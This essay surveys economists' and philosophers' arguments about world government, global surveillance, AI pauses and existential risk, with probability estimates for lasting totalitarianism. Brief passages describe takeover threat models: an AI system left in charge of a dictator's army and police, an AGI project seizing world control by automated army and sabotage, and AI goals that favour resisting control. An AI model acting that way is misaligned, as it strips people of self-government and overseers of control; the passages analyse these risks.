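# Caplan, Hanson and Cowen on world government, AI pauses and existential risk

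## The case for global control, and three economists who doubt it

Bryan Caplan, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, economists at George Mason University, have all written about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. All three distrust the stronger collective control over dangerous technology that many people who study these risks favour. The broadest form of such control is global control, which means any arrangement that binds the whole world's use of a technology. It ranges from a treaty with inspections to a world government, a single political authority with no independent states outside it. Caplan fears that a world government could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Hanson fears that it would end the competition that corrects a society's mistakes. Hanson and Cowen both oppose a pause in the development of artificial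 intelligence.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known case for global control comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

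Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, every dismissed physicist would try to guess the reason. Police could seize batteries and window panes, but never all of them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and electricity, and the authorities execute anyone who holds the forbidden materials.

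The hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, and Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe.

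The argument holds even without madmen. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each Cold War superpower would have had a strong reason to strike first. If global warming were much more severe, billions of ordinary people would each gain a little from doing slight damage, and the total damage would be ruinous. Bostrom also allows for accidents, such as a physics experiment with a hidden flaw in its safety calculations. Control may do little to prevent such accidents, because the evidence would lead even well-coordinated authorities to go ahead.

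Bostrom then considers possible solutions. Halting all technological development would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing the most dangerous research would give us more time but would not remove a lasting vulnerability. Improving human motives would achieve surprisingly little. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Halving their number would cut the risk from easy weapons by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given weapon. If that number could equally well lie anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the group helps only when the number needed is between half the old total and the old total. That interval covers 0.3 of one power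 of ten, or about 7.5% of the full range.

Bostrom thinks a general defence needs both remaining remedies. The first is policing good enough to stop any individual before they act. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, software monitors the feed, and officers intervene when it flags something. He estimates that the system would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. The second remedy is governance strong enough to bind states. If one malicious person with the right biological tools could start a pandemic that kills billions, then a single state that declines to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave every other country at risk, however closely those countries watched their own.

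He also doesn't think the world can safely wait for the danger to appear. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war might annihilate them, yet managed only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might come with only days of warning.

Bostrom hedges all this more than his critics tend to notice. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that the strength of the case for control is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The case is a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he doesn't say whether they do. He leaves the drawbacks of control out of his main argument because he takes them to be well known, but he lists them afterwards. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion.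 A world government would be a single point of failure, and if it came under a pernicious ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Even a monitoring system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could switch it on.

Readers have disputed how far Bostrom goes beyond analysis. Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that it treats the panopticon as Bostrom's plan. Its author replied that the policy summary at the start of Bostrom's paper does call for worldwide real-time surveillance as a requirement for a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction. Both sides are partly right, because Bostrom asserts that such a defence would require surveillance but not that the defence justifies the surveillance.

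### Two supporters: Hughes and Huemer

The sociologist James Hughes wants much more international authority and worries less about its downsides. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk to people who study catastrophic risks, Hughes (2008) told his audience that they had a libertarian bias. He answered an earlier speaker, who had called the risks of government severe, that "there are also risks of anarchy", and that the lack of a government in Somalia harmed the average person more than the worst of Stalin's rule harmed the average Soviet citizen. He asked his listeners to stop indulging a fear of "hypothetical totalitarianism" while real institutions lacked the power to function. For example, the World Health Organization wanted countries to report outbreaks within 24 hours but couldn't make them do it.

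The Somali comparison is weaker than Hughes suggests. He offers no figures for it, and most people in a world without a world government still live under national governments, so their situation is very different from Somalia's. Soviet Russia also had free countries outside it, which a global tyranny would not. His examples of toothless agreements are better evidence, but they support enforcement, not necessarily world government. Hughes has favoured world government since 1978, yet most of his proposals are narrower: inspections backed by troops, a standing United Nations army, and licences and tracking for machines that print DNA. He also concedes that between a quarter and a half of humanity lives under authoritarian rule, so a representative world body would give seats to some odious regimes.

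Michael Huemer is a philosopher at the University of Colorado whose political theory, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes it, leads to philosophical anarchism, the view that nobody has a duty to obey the state. Yet in his blog post *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presents an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer.

He begins by assuming that humanity lasts another million years at eight billion people, each living 80 years. That means 100 trillion people are still to come, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 100 million lives. He then argues that advancing technology produces larger effects at lower cost, and that almost any tool that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues long enough, he concludes, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and someone among the eight billion will want to.

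Huemer considers three responses. Tight restrictions on particular technologies work while the dangerous ones are few and easy to foresee. He argues that defences tend to lose to attacks because destroying takes fewer resources than protecting. The Soviet Union, for example, dropped a plan for missile defence after the American defence secretary Robert McNamara promised to answer it with more missiles. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials. Huemer dislikes this conclusion and asks his readers for something better. When one of them objected that the state is itself an existential risk, he agreed but replied that this does not solve the problem of the lone destroyer.

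The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attack stays cheaper than defence. One episode about missiles does not establish this for viruses, where cheap vaccines or good masks might make defence cheaper. Despite its title, the post defends "a pretty intrusive state" and offers no argument for world government. Its reasoning supports world government only when combined with Bostrom's point about the country that opts out.

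### The three economists and four kinds of control

The three colleagues hold different versions of libertarianism. Caplan argues from common moral intuitions. In a 2009 debate, reprinted in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, he defended liberty against Hanson's standard of efficiency. By that standard, one outcome is better than another if the people who want it would pay more for it than its opponents would pay to prevent it. Hanson writes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he is "not an axiomatic libertarian". He thinks there is too much government because he judges coordination problems milder, and existing governments less competent, than most people suppose. With better mechanisms for governing, he would expect more government, possibly even a world government. Cowen proposed "State Capacity Libertarianism" in *What libertarianism has become and will become*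 (2020), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that markets need strong states, which he distinguishes from very large or tyrannical ones, but he warns that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, as they were in Germany and Japan.

They are also not all arguing against the same thing. Debates about control often run together four arrangements that differ greatly in reach.

The mildest proposal is a pause agreed among developers, in which AI companies stop training more capable models, either for a set time or indefinitely. On its own it falls short of global control, because it creates no new authority and companies that have not signed can carry on. Cowen's objections are to this kind of pause, as are some of Hanson's. Both replied to a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt.

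Under a treaty with verification, states bind themselves and admit inspectors, but they remain independent and can withdraw. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) discusses treaties mainly as a step toward larger institutions. He imagines environmental agreements growing into one omnibus treaty, then into a global agency with real power over national economies, and perhaps eventually into a political union. He writes that world government would not inevitably follow but would become substantially more likely.

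Worldwide surveillance could consist of many national systems built to a common standard, with no government above them. Caplan fears surveillance less than one might expect. He thinks that better surveillance would help a totalitarian regime root out dissent but would probably not make it last longer, because the main danger to such regimes comes from secret doubters inside the ruling party. Hanson (2018) responds to Bostrom more directly. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

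Caplan's chapter and several of Hanson's essays are mainly arguments against world government. Bostrom's argument does not strictly require one, since he allows that powerful multilateral institutions might be enough, or a superpower dominant enough to impose a rule on everyone else in an emergency.

### Weighing one risk against the other

Caplan accepts that the question is one of comparison. If humanity is really doomed without decisive action, he writes, then a small probability of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". Put generally, control is worth having only if

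(c₀ − c₁) × C > (t₁ − t₀) × T + K

Here c₀ is the probability of catastrophe without control and c₁ the probability with it. Likewise, t₀ and t₁ are the probabilities of lasting tyranny without and with control. C and T are the harms from catastrophe and tyranny, and K covers the other costs of control, such as money, lost privacy and useful inventions that control prevents.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that control would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 5%. If the two disasters are equally bad and K is small, control is worthwhile, because it removes six percentage points of risk and adds four. It stops being worthwhile once tyranny is more than one and a half times as bad as catastrophe. It also isn't worthwhile if the vulnerable world hypothesis is only half as likely as first assumed, because the benefit then shrinks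 to three points while the added risk of tyranny stays at four. This is what Bostrom's remark about proportionality means in practice.

A disaster that kills 15% of humanity meets Bostrom's definition of devastation, but civilization might recover from it. A permanent tyranny destroys most of humanity's future prospects, so it is an existential catastrophe by definition. Anyone who uses the first as C and the second as T should not treat the two harms as equal. The argument for control is stronger under the existential version of the hypothesis, but that version is also harder to establish.

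Control might even fail to reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would raise existential risk overall, because it would have to crush dissent to keep its power and because states have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history. But most of those killings belong under the harm of tyranny, and including them under catastrophe as well would be double counting. In favor of control, Bostrom suggests that t₁ could be lower than t₀ if a well-designed system built in calm times prevented a cruder one from being built in a panic. Cowen's warning about rapid growth in state power, though he wrote it about national governments, also suggests that the system built in a panic would be more dangerous.

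To estimate the risk of tyranny from a milder arrangement, we also need to know how much it raises the chance of world government. If a treaty raised that chance by ten percentage points, and a world government raised the chance of lasting tyranny by twenty, the treaty would add only two points by that route. The risk of tyranny may therefore be a decisive objection to world government but only a slight one to inspections. How slight depends on how likely treaties are to lead to world government and how likely world government is to become tyrannical, and there has never been a world government to learn from. Caplan offers estimates anyway, starting with a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

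## Caplan: a world government could make totalitarianism permanent

The 5% estimate comes at the end of Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Most of the other contributors were natural scientists writing about dangers such as asteroids, while Caplan wrote about a disaster that most people might survive. By totalitarianism he means rule that tries to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the economy. Ordinary dictatorship is far more common and, in his view, far less bad.

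Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He thinks these governments needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and that the rest was meant to change people. They were also bad at noticing dangers, because subordinates were afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A totalitarian world government might therefore miss some of the catastrophes it was set up to prevent, although Caplan grants that such regimes can act fast on a threat they take seriously.

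### Why the regimes ended

Caplan's central question is whether the short life of these regimes was "inherent or accidental," as he put it in *What the Future Holds*, an Econlib blog post that previewed the chapter. He argues that it was largely accidental. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. His generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so nothing inside Germany forced him into the wars that destroyed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

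Economic failure doesn't explain the end of Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism either. Communist rule was most secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders would no longer sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping, who won the struggle for power after Mao's death, in effect privatized Chinese farming. Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union in 1985, when the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan thinks the party could have prevented the collapse by considering only hard-liners for the job.

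The succession problem is that a totalitarian regime has to ensure each new leader is as committed as the last. Caplan thinks successors lost their commitment mainly because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were most likely to see those countries for themselves. A regime can close its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can no longer borrow ideas from abroad, and it falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

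A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its future leaders would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Stagnation might even help it last, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous changes. Caplan calls this stable totalitarianism. He adds that a few totalitarian states dividing the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, might be almost as stable, provided none of them liberalized and made the others look bad.

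History provides little evidence for all this. Caplan counts the fall of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Khrushchev also fits the theory poorly. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Caplan said that radical policy changes came within weeks of Stalin's death. Foreign comparisons may have mattered, but a simpler explanation is that Stalin's terror had reached into the party itself, so the men who outlived him had good reason to want it to stop. Senior officials in a totalitarian world state would have the same reason, so they might end the mass killing without any foreign example, although they could still keep a dictatorship.

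North Korea is a problem for the other half of the theory. It has cut itself off and fallen far behind, yet the Kim family has kept power for more than seven decades. Speaking to the Utilitarian Podcast around early 2022, Caplan suggested that nuclear weapons might give the regime "near immortality", and he gave Kim Jong-un an 80% chance of ruling until his death. If that is right, a tyranny can last a very long time in a world of freer countries. A world government would still be worse, since nobody could live outside it, but it would prolong tyranny less than the chapter implies.

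### Technologies that solve the succession problem

Caplan judges technologies by whether they help a totalitarian regime survive a change of leader, so he expects better surveillance to make little difference. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and a camera in every home would have done little to expose secret doubters inside the party.

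Brain scans might expose secret skeptics within the ruling party. The party could also use genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to critical thinking, or take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. Psychiatric drugs might make everyone more docile. Caplan concedes that such a regime could be much less violent than its predecessors, because people would want to do as they were told. Life extension would keep the original leader in place, so the question of a successor would rarely arise.

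Caplan's claim about surveillance looks weaker now than it did in 2008. A system that can search officials' messages and movements for signs of doubt is closer to a loyalty test than to Orwell's two-way television. In an interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that cheap mass surveillance could stabilize a government like China's for a long time. Caplan agreed, provided the government backed the surveillance with threats.

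In the same interview, Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be in power at 80%. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disputed this in a later episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had studied how long dictators last and found that many lose power well before they die. A reply to *Forever Leaders*, an online post about rulers who never age, puts the average gain from immortality at only about four more years in power. Caplan answers that "hardcore" totalitarians differ from typical dictators. Of the regimes he had named, only Pol Pot's in Cambodia fell while its leader lived on. That is a handful of cases, and Nazi Germany barely supports his point, since Hitler died in the defeat that ended his regime. But an average over all dictators doesn't refute Caplan, because a single ruler who kept control for a thousand years would be enough to justify his concern.

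The chapter doesn't discuss what may be the most effective solution to the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who leaves an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep its goals constant. Such a ruler wouldn't need a longer life or a loyal heir. This makes permanent tyranny more plausible, but also less dependent on world government, because a single powerful state could do the same within its borders.

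Caplan doesn't want to ban any of these technologies. He calls it "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk from the secret police in a thousand years. He would leave the technologies to individuals and watch governments closely. He argues that parents who choose their children's genes will want many different things, whereas a government might want conformity.

### The road to a single state

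When Caplan wrote the chapter, he thought world government was improbable in the near future, because countries had been breaking up rather than merging. But he thought it was likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. His model was the European Union, whose members had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without any conquest. Other regions might copy it by forming trading blocs and then political unions, which might eventually merge. Global agencies, such as an environmental agency that grew out of a treaty, could also lead to world government.

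Caplan believes the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement accepts that the world faces a grave danger and that only great sacrifices can avert it. He most fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will persuade countries to unite and that the union will then turn totalitarian. He grants that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he thinks history supports moderation. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved.

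The comparison with poverty is limited because a country can live with poverty for decades while it finds out what works or copies its neighbours, but nobody can learn from an extinction. The comparison does support Caplan's narrower point that people have often exaggerated a problem and then adopted a cure that was worse than the problem.

Caplan has since changed his mind about how a world government might come about. On the Utilitarian Podcast he said it would be amazing if anyone could create one without a third world war. He pointed out that there are more countries than there were fifty years ago, and that the United Nations does little because almost every country belongs to it. He had been similarly dismissive in 2018, when he told 80,000 Hours that nothing much had yet happened to bring the danger closer. These remarks strengthen his case against trying to build a world government,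 since the attempt itself could kill enormous numbers of people. But they weaken the case against treaties, because an inspection agreement is unlikely to grow into a single state if only a world war could produce one.

### Working through the probabilities

Each of Caplan's figures is his estimate of the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admits that the figures involve guesswork and offers them to make the debate clearer.

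| What Caplan assumes about the next 1,000 years | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents control it | 3% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

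For these numbers to be consistent, he must put the probability of a single state at 20% or less. If that probability is p, a single state contributes 0.25 × p to the total risk, and this can't exceed the total of 0.05. His figure should be close to 20%, because a totalitarian world government is itself a single state and nearly all of the 5% must come from that case. But 20% over a thousand years is hard to reconcile with his statement that world government seems likely within a few centuries. If he thought it 60% likely, his estimate of the total risk should be about 15%.

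Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting totalitarianism rises from 0.1% if the number of countries never falls to 25% if there is only one. If some other catastrophe would be equally bad, and we ignore unification's other drawbacks, unification would have to cut the risk of that catastrophe by more than 24.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required cut is about 12.5 points if totalitarianism is half as bad as the catastrophe, and nearly 50 if it is twice as bad. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but his estimate also includes regimes that collapse after a thousand years and leave humanity free to recover.

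Treaties look much better on the same figures. A treaty that raised the chance of a single state by two points would add only 0.02 × 24.9, or about half a point, to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. If it also cut the risk of extinction by one point, it would be worth having unless it had other large drawbacks or lasting totalitarianism was more than twice as bad as extinction.

All of this is only illustrative. The inputs are guesses, and a conditional probability doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk. Part of the 25% may come from cases in which a totalitarian state unifies the world by conquering it. Worlds that keep all their countries for a thousand years may also be safer for other reasons, such as a long peace. Similarly, the drop from 5% to 3% doesn't mean that genetic screening by parents is safer than no screening, because the 5% already includes futures in which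 governments control the technology.

80,000 Hours made a separate estimate for roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed, which multiply to about 0.3%. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. They differ somewhat in scope, because 80,000 Hours includes regimes that control only a large part of the world. It ranks the problem somewhat below its top priorities and says it doesn't know how to weigh the benefits of strong international institutions against the danger that a tyrant captures them.

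### Bostrom's objection and the race to build AI

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically or not begin at all. On that view, there is no need to create a democratic world government to keep a totalitarian one from being founded, and the danger is that the democratic one later becomes totalitarian.

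The reply works only if nobody can unite the world by force. Bostrom had proposed that one country could do so by making a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and using it to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this "highly implausible", because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the first country could exploit it.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep its lead. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Whoever runs the project would decide what the system aims at. If the system could then improve AI research very quickly, the project might soon have technology far beyond anyone else's. It could raise an automated army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects,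 and so become a world government that nobody had voted for.

Forethought also describes what could stop this. A government can monitor a private company and seize control of it. If a government runs the project itself, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips until they get a copy of the model. A large coalition would be harder to check, since it might control the whole chip supply chain.

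The disagreement depends mostly on how fast AI improves. A rival can learn about a new method within a day, but it still needs chips, power and time to use it. If AI improves fast enough, a lead of a few months could be decisive. But a trained model is a file that spies can steal, which supports Caplan. Forethought says only that nobody can rule out such fast progress, but this is enough to make "highly implausible" too confident.

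A real chance of conquest through AI would change the calculation, because the world would then face some risk of tyranny even if nobody tried to unite it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coalition of democracies cut the chance of such a conquest from 3% to 1%. On Caplan's figures, the coalition would lower the overall risk of tyranny as long as it raised the chance of a single world state by less than about eight percentage points.

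Forethought favours such a coalition, under a temporary agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Forethought prefers democracies to a body representing all countries partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries outside the coalition would keep their independence and share the benefits, so some of the outside world that Caplan wants to preserve would remain. But the coalition would find it hard to make that promise credible, since if it were strong enough to dominate everyone, it could also break its word.

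### Caplan on the risk from AI

Caplan's case against unification also depends on how dangerous he thinks the alternatives are. After reading the finished book in August 2008, he wrote on Econlib that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. He wasn't sure that any of the others, including AI, endangered his readers more than air travel. He still thought they deserved study, because if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. But he wrote that no sensible person loses sleep over a risk that small, and that he had never lost sleep over totalitarianism.

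His own estimate of 5% over a thousand years is much larger than one in a million. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.4% in an 80-year lifetime, or 4,000 in a million. He can stay calm if he expects the danger to come late, or if he cares mainly about people alive today. One commenter objected that the end of civilization would also deprive humanity of a future that could last billions of years.

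The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) challenged Caplan to say which step of the argument for AI risk he rejected. The steps are that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and resist control, and that its abilities may grow very quickly. Caplan had asked why the AI nightmare was more compelling than others, given how well technology had served humanity. Yudkowsky replied that a long record of rising living standards would not stop an asteroid that astronomers could see approaching.

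On the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan defended his scepticism with a base rate. He said people have always told exciting stories about new powers, and few have come true. People learned to fly and reached the moon, but have not achieved immortality or invisibility. He added that a betting market giving a 10% chance of very serious AI risk would change his mind a lot. The base-rate argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about which step is false. It would also count against Caplan's own chapter, where an immortal dictator is one of the main dangers.

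Caplan has bet money on his view. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief, and that he was half-jokingly trying to make use of Caplan's habit of winning bets. Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colburn, for $250 against $500, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He noted that AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffed at the idea that it would cause human extinction. These bets reveal little about how small he thinks the risk is because, ignoring interest, he would expect to gain if he put the chance of doom by 2030 anywhere below one half.

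In a third, more informative bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan receives $1,000. He can expect to gain from the bet only if he puts the combined chance of the two extremes below one in six. He expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

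Caplan's record on predicting the speed of AI progress is poor so far. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would do well on his exams by January 2029. He argued that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. According to Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row and would lose this one if an AI got an A-minus or better on five of six midterms. Caplan reported in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that, three months after the bet, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same test, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. One exam is weak evidence about extinction, but it is more relevant to his reply to Bostrom, because the faster AI improves, the less time rivals have to catch up with whoever is ahead.

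## Hanson: a world government would end the competition that corrects mistakes

Caplan fears a state that uses terror to remake its subjects, but Hanson thinks even a mild and popular world government could do permanent harm by stagnating, slowly declining or forbidding people to settle other stars. Countries today can copy what works elsewhere, and those that go badly wrong tend to lose people, wealth or wars to their rivals. A world government would have no rivals to copy or lose to, so it would lack this way of correcting mistakes.

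Around the start of 2010, Hanson thought the world would probably soon try a stronger world government, because states and firms had been growing for centuries. With no outside threats, such a government could more easily survive even if it did harm. But he expected a first attempt to end badly. Large organizations tend to overextend themselves, which he calls the empire bias, and a world government would do so more than most. It would promise more than it could deliver, and its subjects would be less loyal without a foreign enemy to unite them. He advised supporters to improve methods of government first, since a later attempt would have a better chance of lasting.

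The collapse of a world government would be damaging, but humanity can recover from it. Only a world government that survives its own failures could do permanent harm, so most of Hanson's later arguments concern how that might happen.

### Extreme scenarios on both sides

In a reply to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis on 16 November 2018, Hanson argued that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance, as Bostrom did, should also look for unfamiliar harms. He also said he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of lethality. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally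 lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is modest evidence against Bostrom, because his hypothesis is about technologies nobody has invented yet. An index of weapons also doesn't measure the danger from hacking, and both remarks predate today's AI. One reader added that people who steal a weapon don't pay to build it.

Hanson's point about method is stronger. He worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". Some of these scenarios support more governance and others less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. The same problem applies to his own scenarios, several of which are more remote than a homemade plague.

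### The arithmetic of collective suicide

One of those scenarios, also from November 2018, is a world government that chooses to destroy itself. Hanson compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. A world government meant to last trillions of years would need a far longer run of safe periods.

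If the chance of a fatal choice is p in each century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, p would have to be no more than about 0.001%.

The table shows the chance that at least one society survives 1,000 centuries if five societies replace the world government and each runs the same 0.1% risk, but only of destroying itself.

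| Assumption | Chance that someone survives |
|---|---|
| One world government | 37% |
| Five independent societies, and nobody replaces those that die | 90% |
| Five independent societies, and survivors resettle empty land within a century | almost 100% |
| The same, plus a 0.05% chance per century of a disaster that kills all five | 61% |
| The same, plus a 0.1% chance per century of a war that kills all five | 37% |

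The advantage of separate societies comes largely from resettlement. If survivors refill the empty places quickly, humanity dies out only when all five societies fail in the same century, which has a one in a thousand trillion chance of happening. But the last two rows show how easily this advantage can disappear. Modern countries share technologies, ideas and an atmosphere, so their failures aren't independent. They also fight each other, and if a war that kills everyone is as likely as a fatal choice by a single government, separate states are no safer.

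Several of Hanson's readers pointed out that war between rival nuclear states already threatens everyone. A world government would not fully remove that danger, because a civil war inside it could be nuclear from the start. Readers also doubted that governments have moods as people do. With elections every few years, a suicidal mood would have to last to win power, and opposing pressures usually pull politics back from extremes. Past mass suicides mostly involved communities that had just lost a battle, not governments secure from attack.

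One reader applied the suicide rate of individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year, to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years. This calculation, like Hanson's comparison, assumes the risk never falls. If a government started with a 0.1% risk per century and halved it each century by learning from narrow escapes, its total risk over all future time would be below 0.2%. So Hanson's arithmetic is a good reason to demand that a world government keep getting safer, but it doesn't prove that such a government would eventually kill everyone.

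### Decay without a replacement

In *Will World Government Rot?*, from November 2021, Hanson describes a slower kind of failure. Some systems, such as the whole of life on Earth or an industry with many firms, keep innovating, while others decay. As programmers add features to a large program, its parts depend more on one another and each later change takes more work, until eventually the owners discard the program and write a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in a similar way and that empires also decay. Neighbours can overtake or replace a country that decays, but a world government would have no neighbours.

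The evidence is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. He also cites research on market competition that tests for an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at moderate competition. If that pattern holds for countries, more rivalry between them isn't always better.

Hanson leaves open whether global governance must decay, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent that. One reader suggested that a world government should handle only planet-wide threats and basic rights and leave nearly everything else to its parts. Such a government could keep much of the competition Hanson values, provided its parts were free to try different policies.

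Hanson thinks countries may already be losing the ability to correct mistakes through competition. Policies on medicine, finance, nuclear power, aviation and much else have converged around the world, plausibly because officials everywhere belong to one community and hesitate to depart from its consensus. Caplan's estimates, by contrast, depend on the number of independent countries. By Hanson's standard, a world of 200 countries that all follow the same policies has lost much of the benefit of independence.

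### Cultural drift and the danger of competent government

In more recent posts, Hanson extends this worry from policy to culture. He uses the term "cultural drift" for a culture's slide into maladaptive habits when too little competition weeds them out. Maladaptive habits are those that make a society less able to sustain itself and spread. On his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he names cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. When many societies competed, those with maladaptive habits tended to shrink or disappear. Trade, travel and talk have since merged societies into something closer to a single world culture, which changes quickly and has few rivals to expose its mistakes.

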